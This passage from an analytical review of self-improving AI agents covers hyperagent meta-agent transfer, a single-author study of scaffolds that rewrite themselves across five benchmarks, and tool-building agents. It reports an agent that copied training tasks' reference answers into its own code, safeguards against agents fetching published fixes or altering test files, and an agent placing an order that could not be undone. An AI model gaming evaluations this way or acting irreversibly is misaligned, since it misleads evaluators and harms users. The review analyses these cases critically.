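| From the DGM-H | DGM-H | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The worst transferred hyperagent produced a grader that scored 0.54, while the best run from the seed reached only 0.13. Luck doesn't plausibly explain a gap that large, even with only five runs on each side.

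The zero result for the customised DGM is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues label the procedure in this test "DGM", not "DGM-custom", which suggests that it used the original diagnosis prompt, written for GitHub issues. They conclude that the earlier gains depended on customising the system for each domain. That seems right for the system as a whole, but the result is weak evidence about the evolved coding agents, which may have received useless instructions.

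### The benefit lies in the meta agent

A transferred hyperagent includes both its task agent and its meta agent. To find out which one mattered, Zhang and colleagues sorted the edits that had led to each hyperagent by the file they changed. Dropping every edit to the meta agent leaves an evolved task agent with the seed's meta agent, and dropping every edit to the task agent does the reverse. They then measured imp@50 for all four combinations of seed and evolved agents, with five runs each.

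| What they transferred | imp@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The five runs with only the meta agent average 0.606, the same as the five runs with both the meta agent and the evolved task agent. It makes sense that the evolved task agent adds nothing, because it had learned to review papers and write reward functions.

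On its own, the evolved task agent can sometimes be a useful starting point, perhaps because its code for reading the model's answers is sturdier. In one of the five runs, the seed's meta agent turned it into a grader with a gain of 0.56, slightly better than the weakest run with only the meta agent. The other four runs ended below 0.20.

This ablation is the paper's best evidence that something in the editing procedure, rather than in the task-solving code, carried over, but it doesn't show what that was.

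### How much of the gain was the answer format?

The seed scored zero in mathematics, as in paper review, because its answers were in the wrong format. The transferred hyperagents also began at zero in all five cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the change of domain, but the wrong format must also have contributed, since even a very poor grader that returned valid grades would get some right by chance.

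One of the evolved graders contains an estimate that about 35% of the solutions deserve full marks. If that estimate is right, a program that always answered "7" would score around 0.35, more than half of the 0.630. Earning the rest of the score requires judgement about mathematics, but perhaps not much skill from the editor. *ProofAutoGrader*, a handwritten single-prompt grader, scored 0.670 on the same test tasks. Over 50 rounds, the transferred meta agents had improved a grader with a broken answer format until it scored slightly below a good handwritten prompt.

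The individual runs fit this reading. Of the 20 runs in the ablation, nine ended at 0.19 or lower and eleven at 0.54 or higher. This gap suggests that a run either gets past some obstacle or doesn't, and that o4-mini grades reasonably well once it does. If the meta agents differed gradually in skill, some runs would probably have ended in between.

An agent has to look at earlier results to notice such an obstacle, and the test again has no control in which the seed's prompt says where to find them. If a seed with that prompt also reached 0.6, the transferable skill would amount to reading the test results before editing. This is a real improvement and works in any domain, but a person could have added it to the seed's prompt in a minute.

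The choice of agents may have added to the effect. In paper review, fixing the format raises a score from zero to about 0.5 in one step. An agent whose three children all did this would have a growth score of 0.30, far higher than P's in the example above. The criterion can therefore favour editors that are good at repairing answer formats, which is also the first way to gain points on the mathematics test.

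Mathematics grading also resembles paper review, since both require a model to read a long text and choose a verdict from a short list. A meta agent that has learned to check whether a reviewer accepts nearly every paper can use the same check on a grader that gives nearly every answer full marks. Because the test used only one target domain, we don't know whether the transferred meta agents would help with tasks that don't involve choosing a label, such as repairing code or planning a route.

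### The tracker and the memory

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to the performance tracker and the persistent memory that the agents wrote for themselves. They infer this from reading the code, since no ablation tests the effect of either tool on its own.

The tracker is a small Python class that records the generation number, domain, score and time after each generation. It can report the best, worst and average score. It also computes a trend, which is the average of the last five scores minus the average of the five before them. If five generations of reviewers average 0.50 and the next five average 0.56, the trend is +0.06. With fewer than ten records, it returns no trend.

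Averaging is sensible because single scores on 100 papers are noisy. However, consecutive generations in an archive often descend from different parents, so a rising trend shows that the search is going well but not which edit helped. Zhang and colleagues credit the tracker with identifying the changes that led to lasting improvements. The published class doesn't do this by itself, since its records have no required field for the parent or the edit. The meta agent would have to add that information or infer it from other sources.

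One note in the memory lists wording that had made a reviewer too lenient, including "fair" and "recognize". A note like this is useful only for reviewing papers, but the habit of writing and consulting notes could help in any domain.

A third piece of code is simpler and may matter more. It searches the results folder, counts successes and failures in up to ten files, collects any error messages, and puts the success rate into the meta agent's prompt. The published version takes the last ten files in whatever order the computer lists them, although the comment beside it calls them recent. Even so, a 0% success rate in the prompt is a clear sign that something basic is wrong.

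### Continuing for 200 rounds

Freezing the meta agent is the right way to measure its skill, but a hyperagent normally keeps rewriting its meta agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the full DGM-H on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, starting either from the transferred hyperagents or from the seed. If self-improvement compounds, the transferred hyperagents should increase their initial lead.

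The median test score was 0.640 (0.550–0.720) with transfer and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) from scratch, a difference of three tasks in 100 that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues argue that gains are harder to achieve at higher scores, so a small difference may still be meaningful. That would make a real three-point gain more important, but it is not evidence that the gain is real.

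In the frozen runs, where transferred meta agents could not change themselves, they produced graders with a median score of 0.630 after 50 rounds. With 200 rounds and the freedom to rewrite the editor, the median rose only to 0.640. The seed made no progress in 50 rounds with a frozen editor, but it nearly caught up when it could change the editor and had more rounds. This suggests that transfer gives a faster start rather than a higher final score.

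A faster start is still useful if the earlier search has already been run. By the paper's estimates, 200 rounds of mathematics grading use roughly 88 million tokens, and the search on papers and robots that produced a transferred hyperagent used nearly as many. Someone who only wanted a mathematics grader would therefore do better to start from the seed.

### Starting from a published grader

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred meta agent a starting task agent that already returned valid grades, so the format problem did not arise. This task agent was ProofAutoGrader, which *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced along with IMO-GradingBench. After 200 rounds of the DGM-H, the best resulting grader scored 0.700 on the test tasks, compared with ProofAutoGrader's 0.670. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

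The full benchmark includes the 200 tasks that guided the edits and the selection, so it isn't an independent test, but it is large enough to show where the gain came from. ProofAutoGrader tends to treat solutions as either perfect or worthless. The evolved grader recognised 43 "almost correct" solutions, up from ProofAutoGrader's 13, and 72 with partial progress, up from 47. It still missed most of them, since the reported percentages imply totals of about 162 and 238. It was also too strict with correct solutions more often, recognising about 86% of them, down from 92%.

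The average size of the errors hardly changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175, probably because many of the corrected mistakes were small. Confusing "almost" with "correct", or "partial" with "incorrect", puts a grade off by one point out of seven.

The edits resemble what a careful person might write after reading a list of mistakes. The evolved prompt requires the grader to check each milestone in the marking guidelines before giving zero. It also lists common errors with counts from earlier tests, such as 11 solutions with partial progress that had received zero. But it accumulated contradictions. It describes a grade of 6 as rare, at about 5% of solutions, and elsewhere instructs the grader to give 6 when in doubt. One passage rules out credit for a milestone that is 80% complete, and a later one instructs the grader to be lenient when a milestone is substantially achieved.

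This experiment shows that the DGM-H can improve a grader that already works, at least by a few points. It doesn't show that the transferred meta agent was needed, because Zhang and colleagues report no run in which the seed's meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader. Repeating that comparison several times would test transferable editing skill better than the main comparison does, since neither meta agent could gain anything by fixing the format.

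Neither grader is good enough to use alone. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports a correlation of 0.87 between ProofAutoGrader and human experts across 170 internal systems, but ranking systems is easier than grading one solution correctly. The paper recommends using the grader alongside human checking when individual results have to be accurate.

### Related tests and the question of acceleration

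Later work doesn't yet show how general the result is. *MetaShare* (2026), which describes a system with several meta agents and a shared memory, reuses the published DGM-H scores for mathematics grading rather than rerunning the experiments, so it is not a replication.

A closer parallel is HMED, a method in *Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026). It learns a "meta-skill", a reusable guide for revising an agent's skills. The test freezes this guide, deletes the skills it helped build, has the agent develop new ones on unfamiliar tasks, and then scores the result on a separate set of tasks. HMED beat MetaSkill-Evolve, another method that learns such a guide, by 1.16 points with one model and 0.55 with another. Both sets of tasks came from a single test set, so the experiment tests transfer to new tasks more than to new domains, and the margins are tiny next to the hyperagents' 0.630.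 However, HMED was compared with a trained competitor, whereas the hyperagents were compared with a seed that couldn't get its answers accepted.

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested hyperagents independently, on games. It measured how well the improved agent itself played a game it had not practised, so the results are not direct evidence about imp@k. Practice on one game helped with another game of the same category in two of six cases and with a game from a different category in five of eight, or seven of fourteen overall. This fits the ablation, in which evolved task agents did not transfer reliably.

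Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, which they describe as a long-term motivation. Improvement would accelerate if each better editor made the next improvement faster or larger. One could test this by taking meta agents from several points along one lineage, starting them all from the same working grader, and checking whether imp@50 keeps rising. The transfer test compares only two points, the seed and one selected descendant per run.

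## One model in two roles: a 49-line agent evolved on five benchmarks at once

In the hyperagent experiments, the task agent and the meta agent were separate pieces of code, often running on different models. Xu (2026), in *Self-Evolving Harness on Multiple Tasks with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, used one frozen model on one scaffold for both roles. The model solves a batch of tasks, then starts a fresh session, reads the records of those attempts and edits the code that runs it. Xu posted the preprint in September 2026 and revised it in November.

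A better way of handling long files helps this agent both solve tasks and read its own logs at the next update. The DGM relied on a similar overlap, which existed only because both of its jobs were Python programming. Here the overlap comes from the shared scaffold, but it is still partial. For example, a rule for dealing with bank customers doesn't make the agent a better editor.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most similar system, in which an agent also improves its own scaffold without engineers or a stronger model. According to Xu, that agent only writes a structured plan, which a separate program applies to preset components. Xu's agent can edit any scaffold file directly.

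### The 49-line seed

The seed is a single Python file with a system prompt of a few sentences, a tool that runs shell commands, and a loop. The loop calls the model, runs the commands in its reply, adds their output to the conversation, and stops when the model replies without using a tool. The seed doesn't limit how long a command runs or how much text it returns, and it has no way to recover from errors.

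The scaffold works through two fixed functions, one that sends messages to the model and one that runs a command in the task's environment. People also set the model, the tasks, the graders, the update prompt, the number of iterations and a few checks on each new version. The agent may change everything else. Each accepted version replaces the previous one, so there is no archive and no rule for choosing parents.

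### One iteration

The first stage has five iterations. In each one, the agent attempts 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench 2.1: long engineering jobs in a terminal, such as building software
- GAIA2: requests in simulated phone apps, where new messages keep arriving
- OfficeQA Pro: calculations from nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins
- τ³-Bench banking: conversations with a simulated bank customer
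- SWE-bench Pro: issues in large codebases

The outer program then gives the agent its source code and the complete records of all 60 attempts, with scores and the graders' output. From the second iteration on, the agent also gets the record of its previous update session. It receives all this material unsorted and unsummarised. According to the prompt, the new version will face unseen tasks, some from different benchmarks, so memorising tasks is worthless. The prompt contains no instructions on which records to read first or what to change.

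The agent also keeps a file of notes that stays with the scaffold, where it records which edits worked, which earlier judgements were wrong and what to try next. In one run, it claimed that a size limit on images would prevent crashes in visual tasks. At the fourth update, it noted that this was too broad and added a check of the image format.

A new version may change only the scaffold's own files. It must change something besides the notes, stay within a limit on new lines, and complete a trial task with a mock model. If the update fails, the agent gets the record of the failed session and tries to repair the scaffold to prevent the same failure. If that repair fails, an earlier version of the scaffold makes the next attempt, since a broken scaffold may be unable to fix itself. In the main experiments, the system needed a repair only once, after GLM-5.3-Flash wrote a test script that never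 finished. The repair added a time limit on commands.

None of these checks involves the score, so a version that runs but does worse will replace a better one. ELITE has the same weakness. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, a survey with its own theoretical analysis, work out what a safe acceptance rule would need. Suppose the system compares up to $K$ candidates with the current version in each of $T$ rounds, using $m$ fresh tasks per round. To keep the total risk of accepting a harmful change below $\delta$, the measured gain must exceed

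$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(KT/\delta)}{m}}$$

Xu's first stage has five rounds with one candidate each. With $\delta = 0.05$, verifying an improvement from a measured gain of five points would take about 3,700 fresh tasks per round. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows why a small experiment can't verify every modest improvement. A much smaller comparison could still catch a severe drop.

### A shrinking limit on new lines

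Xu treats the evolution of a scaffold like the training of a neural network. The code takes the place of the network's parameters, and the number of new lines takes the place of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Training often begins with large steps and ends with small ones, so the limit on new lines follows a cosine schedule that is common in training:

$$a_t = 100 + \frac{500 - 100}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{4}\right), \qquad t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$$

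The cosine is 1 in the first iteration, which gives a limit of 500 lines. In the second it is about 0.707, which gives $100 + 200 \times 1.707 \approx 441$. The remaining limits are 300, 159 and 100. Deleted lines and notes don't count toward the limit, but a modified line counts as a new one.

Xu introduced the limit after trial runs without one. In one run, the scaffold grew from 49 to 1,210 lines in five iterations and still gained 232 lines in the fourth. The concern is that some of this code fits only individual training tasks. Other early experiments, on GAIA2 alone, show that this can happen. Each run divided 120 task attempts into batches of a different size.

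| Attempts per update | Updates | Training score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | | 31.7% | 44.0% |
| 12 | 10 | 55.0% | 47.0% |
| 24 | 5 | 48.3% | 54.0% |
| 60 | 2 | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| 120 | 1 | 40.0% | 43.0% |

With batches of 12, the agent copied the text and reference answers of training tasks into its code. Its training score rose by 23 points and its held-out score by three. With a single batch of 120, the records were too long for the model to read, so the only update achieved nothing. Each held-out score comes from one run on 100 tasks, so the scores can't show which batch size is best, but the copied answers are direct evidence of memorisation.

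The line limit may not have prevented this in the main experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added 262, 91, 54, 32 and 20 lines in its first run, far fewer than allowed. Xu notes that it wrote less than in the trials, which used a higher reasoning setting. The limit mattered more for GLM-5.3, which added 498 lines in the first iteration and 91 in the last. Wei and colleagues also point out that small code edits alone don't make the whole update process stable. For example, a single short rule can change what an agent does on every task.

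### What the agents built

In its first run, GPT-5.6 Sol expanded the scaffold to 430 lines, making most of the important changes in the first update. The agent had found that one command printed about 16 MB of logs, which made the next request too long for the model, and that some tasks' time had gone to a command that never returned.

The agent therefore limited how long commands can run and how long their output can be. If a command returns more than 48,000 characters, the scaffold keeps the beginning and end and suggests a more precise command. The agent also added history compaction. Once the conversation exceeds 360,000 characters, the scaffold keeps the first two messages and about 170,000 characters of the most recent ones, and deletes the rest.

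The agent took longer to develop a review of its finished work. In the second iteration, it added a request to check the result before finishing. It then wrote in its notes that a check in the same conversation tends to repeat the original reasoning. In the third iteration, it changed the scaffold to clear the conversation and review the result with only the task and the files. On one OfficeQA task, the agent first calculated 42,587 million euros. During the review, it found that later bulletins had revised one row of the table, and it changed its answer to the correct figure, 44,174 million.

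Xu evolved a scaffold with GPT-5.6 Sol three times. All three runs added truncation, time limits and compaction in the first iteration. Only two tried an independent review, and one of those later went back to a check in the original conversation. Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, also truncate long outputs and limit running times. The agents may have derived these features from their logs, but the model could also have known them from training.

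The three runs also differed in whether they kept the provider's discount for repeated input, which nobody had asked the agent to consider. In two of them, the scaffold rewrote older parts of the conversation before every call, so the discount no longer applied. Those runs cost \$650 and \$624, while the third cost \$203 for a similar number of tokens.

### Results on held-out tasks

Xu evolved scaffolds with four models and tested them on tasks that the search had not used. The held-out sets range from 29 tasks on Terminal-Bench to 100 on GAIA2 and SWE-bench Pro, with repeated attempts on the three smaller sets. The table gives the change in points from the seed. For the last column, the GLM models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex.

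| Model | Terminal-Bench | GAIA2 | OfficeQA | Banking | SWE-bench Pro | Average | Codex or Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +12.6 | −3.0 | +6.8 | +10.8 | −1.0 | +5.26 | +5.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +18.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.9 | +7.3 | +4.95 | +3.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.3 | 0.0 | +1.4 | −4.1 | +2.0 | +1.93 | +1.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | −15.0 | +2.1 | −16.2 | −17.0 | −9.23 | +8.30 |

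The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are averages of three evolution runs, while the other models had one run each. The 95% interval for GLM-5.3-Flash includes zero. Xu's intervals account for variation between held-out tasks but not between evolution runs, which can be large. In an early experiment with two benchmarks, three runs with identical settings scored 47%, 41% and 34% on GAIA2. The gain for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore better established than the slightly larger gain for GLM-5.3.

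For the three models that improved, the evolved scaffold was about as good as the commercial one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.08 points higher with its own scaffold than with Codex, with an interval from −2.14 to +4.48. An earlier version of the preprint put the lead at 2.99 points and described the scaffold as surpassing Codex, which the later figures don't support. Matching Codex with a few hundred lines of code is a good result, though a commercial agent also has to do things these benchmarks don't measure.

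Codex and the evolved scaffolds have similar averages but different weaknesses. Codex starts services inside its own terminal session, so they stop when the session ends, and it fails Terminal-Bench tasks that need a service to keep running. The evolved scaffolds take longer on each call to a tool in the task's environment and miss deadlines on GAIA2.

To find out where the gains came from, Xu paired runs of the seed and the evolved scaffold on the same task and attributed any difference in score to what went wrong in the lower-scoring run. For GPT-5.6 Sol, fewer errors such as overlong requests contributed 2.51 points, fewer timeouts contributed 2.52, and changes in wrong answers contributed −0.07. The evolved scaffold helped the agent finish more runs, but it didn't produce more correct answers in runs that would have finished anyway. For GLM-5.3, fewer wrong answers accounted for 3.29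 of the 5.26 points gained, although the interval for that part starts barely above zero.

Much of the improvement therefore depends on how bare the seed was. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a public score of 89.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminus 2, a lightweight scaffold. The scaffold from Xu's first run scored 83.9%. The settings and task sets differ, so the two scaffolds can't be ranked, but a simple scaffold like Terminus 2 would have been a harder baseline to beat than the seed.

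Xu also took precautions against cheating. Every task description forbids the agent from looking up published solutions, and the reference answers enter the environment only after the agent has finished. A script searched every evaluation record for suspicious steps, such as downloading an existing fix or changing the test files. Independent agents examined whatever the script flagged and confirmed no cases of cheating in the reported evaluations. Xu is the preprint's only author and organised both the experiment and the audit, so a replication by another group would be especially valuable.

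### Why the weakest result came from a weaker model

GPT-5.6 Luna is a much cheaper model than Sol, and its evolved scaffold did more harm than good. The next table compares each run's outcome under the seed and the evolved scaffold, as a percentage of all runs.

| Model | Passed with the seed | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
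| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 6.5% | 15.7% |

Some runs would change their outcome even with the same scaffold, because models don't respond identically each time. But for Luna, the losses are more than twice the gains. Timeouts rose from 5.6% of runs to 30.6%. In 89 of 100 GAIA2 runs, the agent read the user's request and then deleted it when it compacted the conversation.

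Sol's first scaffold had a milder version of the same flaw. In banking conversations, the customer's request comes after the two messages that the compaction rule protects. The scaffold compacted the conversation in 11 runs. It deleted the request in all of them, and only one passed. Banking conversations seldom grew long enough to trigger the rule, so the flaw lowered Sol's average only slightly.

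Luna gained 8.30 points with Codex, more than any other model gained from a commercial scaffold. It could make good use of a better scaffold but did not write one in this run. It did write better scaffolds in trials on Terminal-Bench alone, at the highest reasoning setting, where three of its four evolved scaffolds raised its held-out score from 51.7% to 62.1%. Five different kinds of task may have been too much for it to consider at once, but with only one run we can't rule out bad luck.

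Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, seem to have found the opposite. They had seven models write scaffold updates, then measured how much these editors and other models gained from them. On each of three benchmarks, the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much more in how well they used the updates. On SWE-bench Verified, the mid-strength Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, while the stronger Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 and the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4. The weakest models often didn't load the new instructions, or stopped following them partway through a task.

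The difference probably lies in what the editors could change. Lin and colleagues let them rewrite prompts, memories and skills, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of work. An agent can ignore a poor skill, but Xu's agent rewrites the control code, which runs regardless, so one mistake can delete the user's request on task after task. In Lin and colleagues' study, the weakest models had trouble using good updates. Luna worked well with Codex, but the scaffold it wrote for itself made its performance worse.

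### Five unseen benchmarks

Xu next took the scaffold from GPT-5.6 Sol's first run and tested it on five benchmarks that had not been used to evolve it. The average score rose by 12.5 points, more than twice the gain on held-out tasks from the original five benchmarks. The evolved scaffold scored 0.30 points lower than Codex, with an interval from −3.55 to +2.83.

The five benchmarks cover very different work, and the seed crashed on one of them far more often than on the others.

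| Benchmark | Kind of task | Held-out tasks | Seed runs that crashed on overlong input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | issues in Python projects | 100 | 1% |
| DeepSWE | new features in several languages | 53 | 4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | research questions over about 100,000 saved web pages | 100 | 65% |
| APEX-Agents | banking, consulting and legal work | 100 | 2% |
| Claw-Eval | online services, images, video and dialogue | 100 | 2% |

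On BrowseComp-Plus, a broad search can print millions of characters. The seed put all of them into the conversation, and the next request failed. The evolved scaffold shortened the output, so the agent could narrow its search and continue. It correctly answered 57 of the 65 questions on which the seed had crashed, and its score on the benchmark rose from 34% to 90%, compared with 93% for Codex.

The earlier version of the preprint reported an average gain of 12.64 points across the five benchmarks, of which 11.2 points came from a 56-point gain on one benchmark. The average on the other four rose only from 63.8 to 65.6, and Codex averaged 65.0 on those four. The evolved scaffold scored highest on DeepSWE, and the three scaffolds had similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, APEX-Agents and Claw-Eval.

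The improvement on BrowseComp-Plus is still transfer, because the agent learned to truncate output on terminal and software tasks and the same rule worked for research questions. But the size of the gain depends mostly on how often the seed crashed, not on how much the agent had learned about working in new domains. With a different fifth benchmark, the average gain could have been close to two points.

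Evolving a scaffold does not always produce gains of that size. Xia and colleagues evolved scaffolds for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, starting from Mini-SWE, an established scaffold that scored 73.2% on DeepSWE. Their reproduction of Meta-Harness improved results on its training tasks but lowered the DeepSWE score to 69.0%. The method from *Self-Harness* scored 73.5%, with no detectable change from the starting scaffold.

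### Learning Claw-Eval and losing part of GAIA2

In the second stage, Xu continued from the scaffold of Sol's first run and let the agent adapt it to Claw-Eval over two more iterations, limited to 200 and 100 new lines respectively. Each batch had 40 new Claw-Eval tasks and 20 tasks that the agent had solved in the first stage. Xu included the old tasks so that the agent would account for what the scaffold still had to do, a technique called replay.

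The agent's main problem on Claw-Eval was running out of time. Many tasks with images or video have a ten-minute limit, and the agent kept viewing frames until the time was up. It failed to deliver in time on 22 of the 34 held-out tasks of this kind. It then limited itself to four images per reply and 24 per task, and later added deadlines. Once the agent has viewed 12 images, the scaffold prompts it after six minutes to start building the result and withdraws its tools after 500 seconds. After these changes, the timeouts disappeared.

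On those 34 tasks, the score rose by 10.4 points, with an interval from 0.75 to 20.3. Over all 100 Claw-Eval tasks, it rose by 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero, which implies that scores on the other 66 tasks fell by about 1.5 points on average. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 17.0 points on the visual tasks in the same stage but only 2.8 overall, so its scores on the other tasks fell by about 4.5 on average. In one of those tasks, the model had previously used a text-recognition tool on a scanned document and answered correctly, but the new scaffold led it to view the document page by page until time ran out.

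Sol's average on the original five benchmarks fell from 60.7 to 58.0, though the interval for this change just includes zero. The nine-point drop on GAIA2 is clearer, and Xu traced that drop to a single rule.

Three of the four GAIA2 tasks replayed in the last iteration had failed. In one, the agent asked the user a question, received no answer and placed an order that it couldn't undo. According to the message tool's description, a successful call ends the agent's turn. The agent concluded that its scaffold hadn't enforced this, and added a rule that ends the whole task after such a message.

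| GAIA2 category (20 tasks each) | Solved before stage two | Solved after | Change | Old tasks in the last batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 8 | 0 | −8 | none |
| Search | 19 | 17 | −2 | one |
| Time | 1 | 0 | −1 | none |
| Ambiguity | 8 | 8 | 0 | one |
| Execution | 11 | 13 | +2 | two |

In an adaptability task, the situation changes after the agent's first message, and the agent has to keep working. The new rule made it stop at that point. The agent still solved 38 tasks in total across the three categories with replayed tasks, but in the two categories without any, the number solved fell from nine to zero. The agent had added the rule in the final iteration, so no later batch could expose the mistake. Xu suggests replaying more tasks, drawn from every category, and running the old tasks once more before evolution ends.

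## Agents that build tools or rewrite their source code while in use

The systems described so far change before anyone uses them and then stay fixed. Other agents change while they work, for example by writing a tool mid-task or replacing their own program after a user complains. This helps with tasks that nobody could anticipate, but it removes the usual way to judge whether a change was good, because real questions rarely come with known answers.

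An agent that changes its code while in use can mostly check only that the new code runs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Yunjue Agent Tech Report*, argue that tools are the best starting point for this kind of self-improvement, because a program either succeeds or raises an error, which the agent can notice without outside help. This signal is useful, but it misses mistakes that raise no error, such as a tool reading the German amount "1.250,00" as 1.25 instead of 1,250.

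The changes also differ in how long they last. Alita and Yunjue Agent keep their tools and MOSS replaces the running program, while Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after every task. Its developers call it self-evolving, but it does not meet the requirement that changes persist, which Gao and colleagues set and another survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), shares.

### Alita: tools built from open-source code

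Alita is a general assistant from 2025 whose developers aimed for "minimal predefinition" and "maximal self-evolution", meaning that people supply a few general parts and the agent builds the rest. It has two fixed roles, a manager agent that plans the task and puts the answer together, and a web agent that searches for information and code. The manager also has three tools written by people, one for assessing which capabilities are missing, one for writing scripts and one for running them.

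Suppose Alita gets a question that depends on a video's subtitles. Its manager determines that it has no tool for reading them, and its web agent finds an open-source library that can. The manager then writes a script that uses the library and another to install the first script's dependencies, and runs both in a separate environment. If the installation fails, Alita tries looser version requirements, and it drops the tool if that doesn't help. If the script produces the expected result, Alita saves it in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, so that other agents can use it too. Alita's published design has no step for merging tools that do nearly the same thing.

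The main test was GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, everyday reasoning and tool use. *Phronix* (2026), which presents a later agent that also builds and keeps tools, gives Alita's score as 75.15% with one attempt per question. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67.36%. Alita used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for its result, but scored only 43.6% with GPT-4o mini. The developers don't report a run with the same models but without tool-writing, so we can't tell how much of the score comes from the tools.

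Alita's developers tested whether its tools are useful to another agent. They gave the tools Alita had written while answering GAIA questions to Open Deep Research, the agent on which they had largely based Alita. Open Deep Research's score on GAIA rose from 27.9% to 33.9% with GPT-4o and from 21.8% to 29.1% with GPT-4o mini. The percentages fit a set of 165 questions, which would make the gains ten and twelve questions. The tools therefore seem to work in a different scaffold and with a weaker model. But Alita had written them for GAIA and the test also used GAIA, so the result doesn't show that they help with new questions.

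### Live-SWE-agent: new tools for every issue

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, started from mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. They made two changes, both to the text that the model reads. In the opening prompt, they explained how to write a tool as a Python script, asked for at least a simple editing tool, and noted that tools don't have to be general. They also added a short message after each command, asking the model to review its steps and decide whether another tool would help.

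Everything else stays fixed, and a single agent does all the work. It has no separate procedure for testing tools, so it finds out whether a tool works by using it. It also has nothing to merge, because the tools disappear when the task ends.

Some of these tools fix small weaknesses of the shell. For example, the standard command `sed` reports success even when it can't find the text it should replace, whereas the agent's own editing tool prints a warning. Other tools are built for a single issue. One displays library catalogue records in the MARC format, which are hard to read directly.

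On SWE-bench Verified, the agent did slightly better than mini-SWE-agent with all four models.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | +\$0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | −\$0.01 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | +\$0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | +\$0.02 |

The gains are 16 to 24 tasks out of 500. Since all four comparisons favor Live-SWE-agent, a small improvement is probably real, although Xia and colleagues generally took the baseline scores from earlier publications instead of running both agents side by side. On SWE-bench Pro with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Live-SWE-agent scored 45.8%, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of code and hand-designed tools. The difference is 16 tasks out of 731, which could be luck. Even so, adding a prompt and a reminder worked about as well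 as SWE-agent's extensive engineering.

In an ablation on 50 Verified tasks, the agent solved 62% without tools, 64% with the new opening prompt alone, and 76% with the reminder as well. This 14-point gain is probably partly luck, because the same model gained only 4.8 points on the full benchmark. It is also unclear whether the reminder works by producing tools, because the average number of tools rose only from 2.92 to 3.28 per task. The reminder also makes the model reconsider its progress after every step, which might help by itself. A reminder that didn't mention tools would have been a good control.

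Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with SICA, the DGM and HGM on the 60 tasks from the HGM experiments. It scored 65.0%, and the best of the other three scored 56.7% after a search that took more than 500 hours. Live-SWE-agent's lead may owe more to the model than to the method. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the default model in these experiments, scored 70.6% on the full benchmark in mini-SWE-agent without writing any tools. The result therefore may not be a strong argument against evolving an agent in advance.

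The same prompt can make weak models perform much worse, because it adds the job of building tools, which they may not be able to do. On the 50-task subset, GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. In Xu's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna also did worse with the scaffold it wrote for itself.

### Deciding which tools to keep

Live-SWE-agent writes about three tools per task, so it would write some 1,600 for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, many of them near copies of the same editor. Xia and colleagues suggest, as future work, saving the useful ones. But a saved tool's faults would affect every later task that uses it, so a growing library can become a hazard.

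*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes UCT, an agent that puts each new tool through two checks. UCT starts with a set of core tools. When it needs one that doesn't exist, it writes a short specification and hands the job to a separate loop, which keeps programming details out of the main conversation. There, the model writes the tool and a test script. The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and another model reviews the code. If either check fails, the first model tries again using the error messages and criticism.

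These checks are stricter than confirming that the tool runs, but the model that writes the tool also writes its test. If it misreads "1.250,00" as 1.25, its test will probably expect 1.25 too, and only the reviewer could catch the mistake. Between tasks, UCT merges duplicate tools in its library and removes tools that are rarely used or often fail.

### Yunjue Agent: six roles and one growing library

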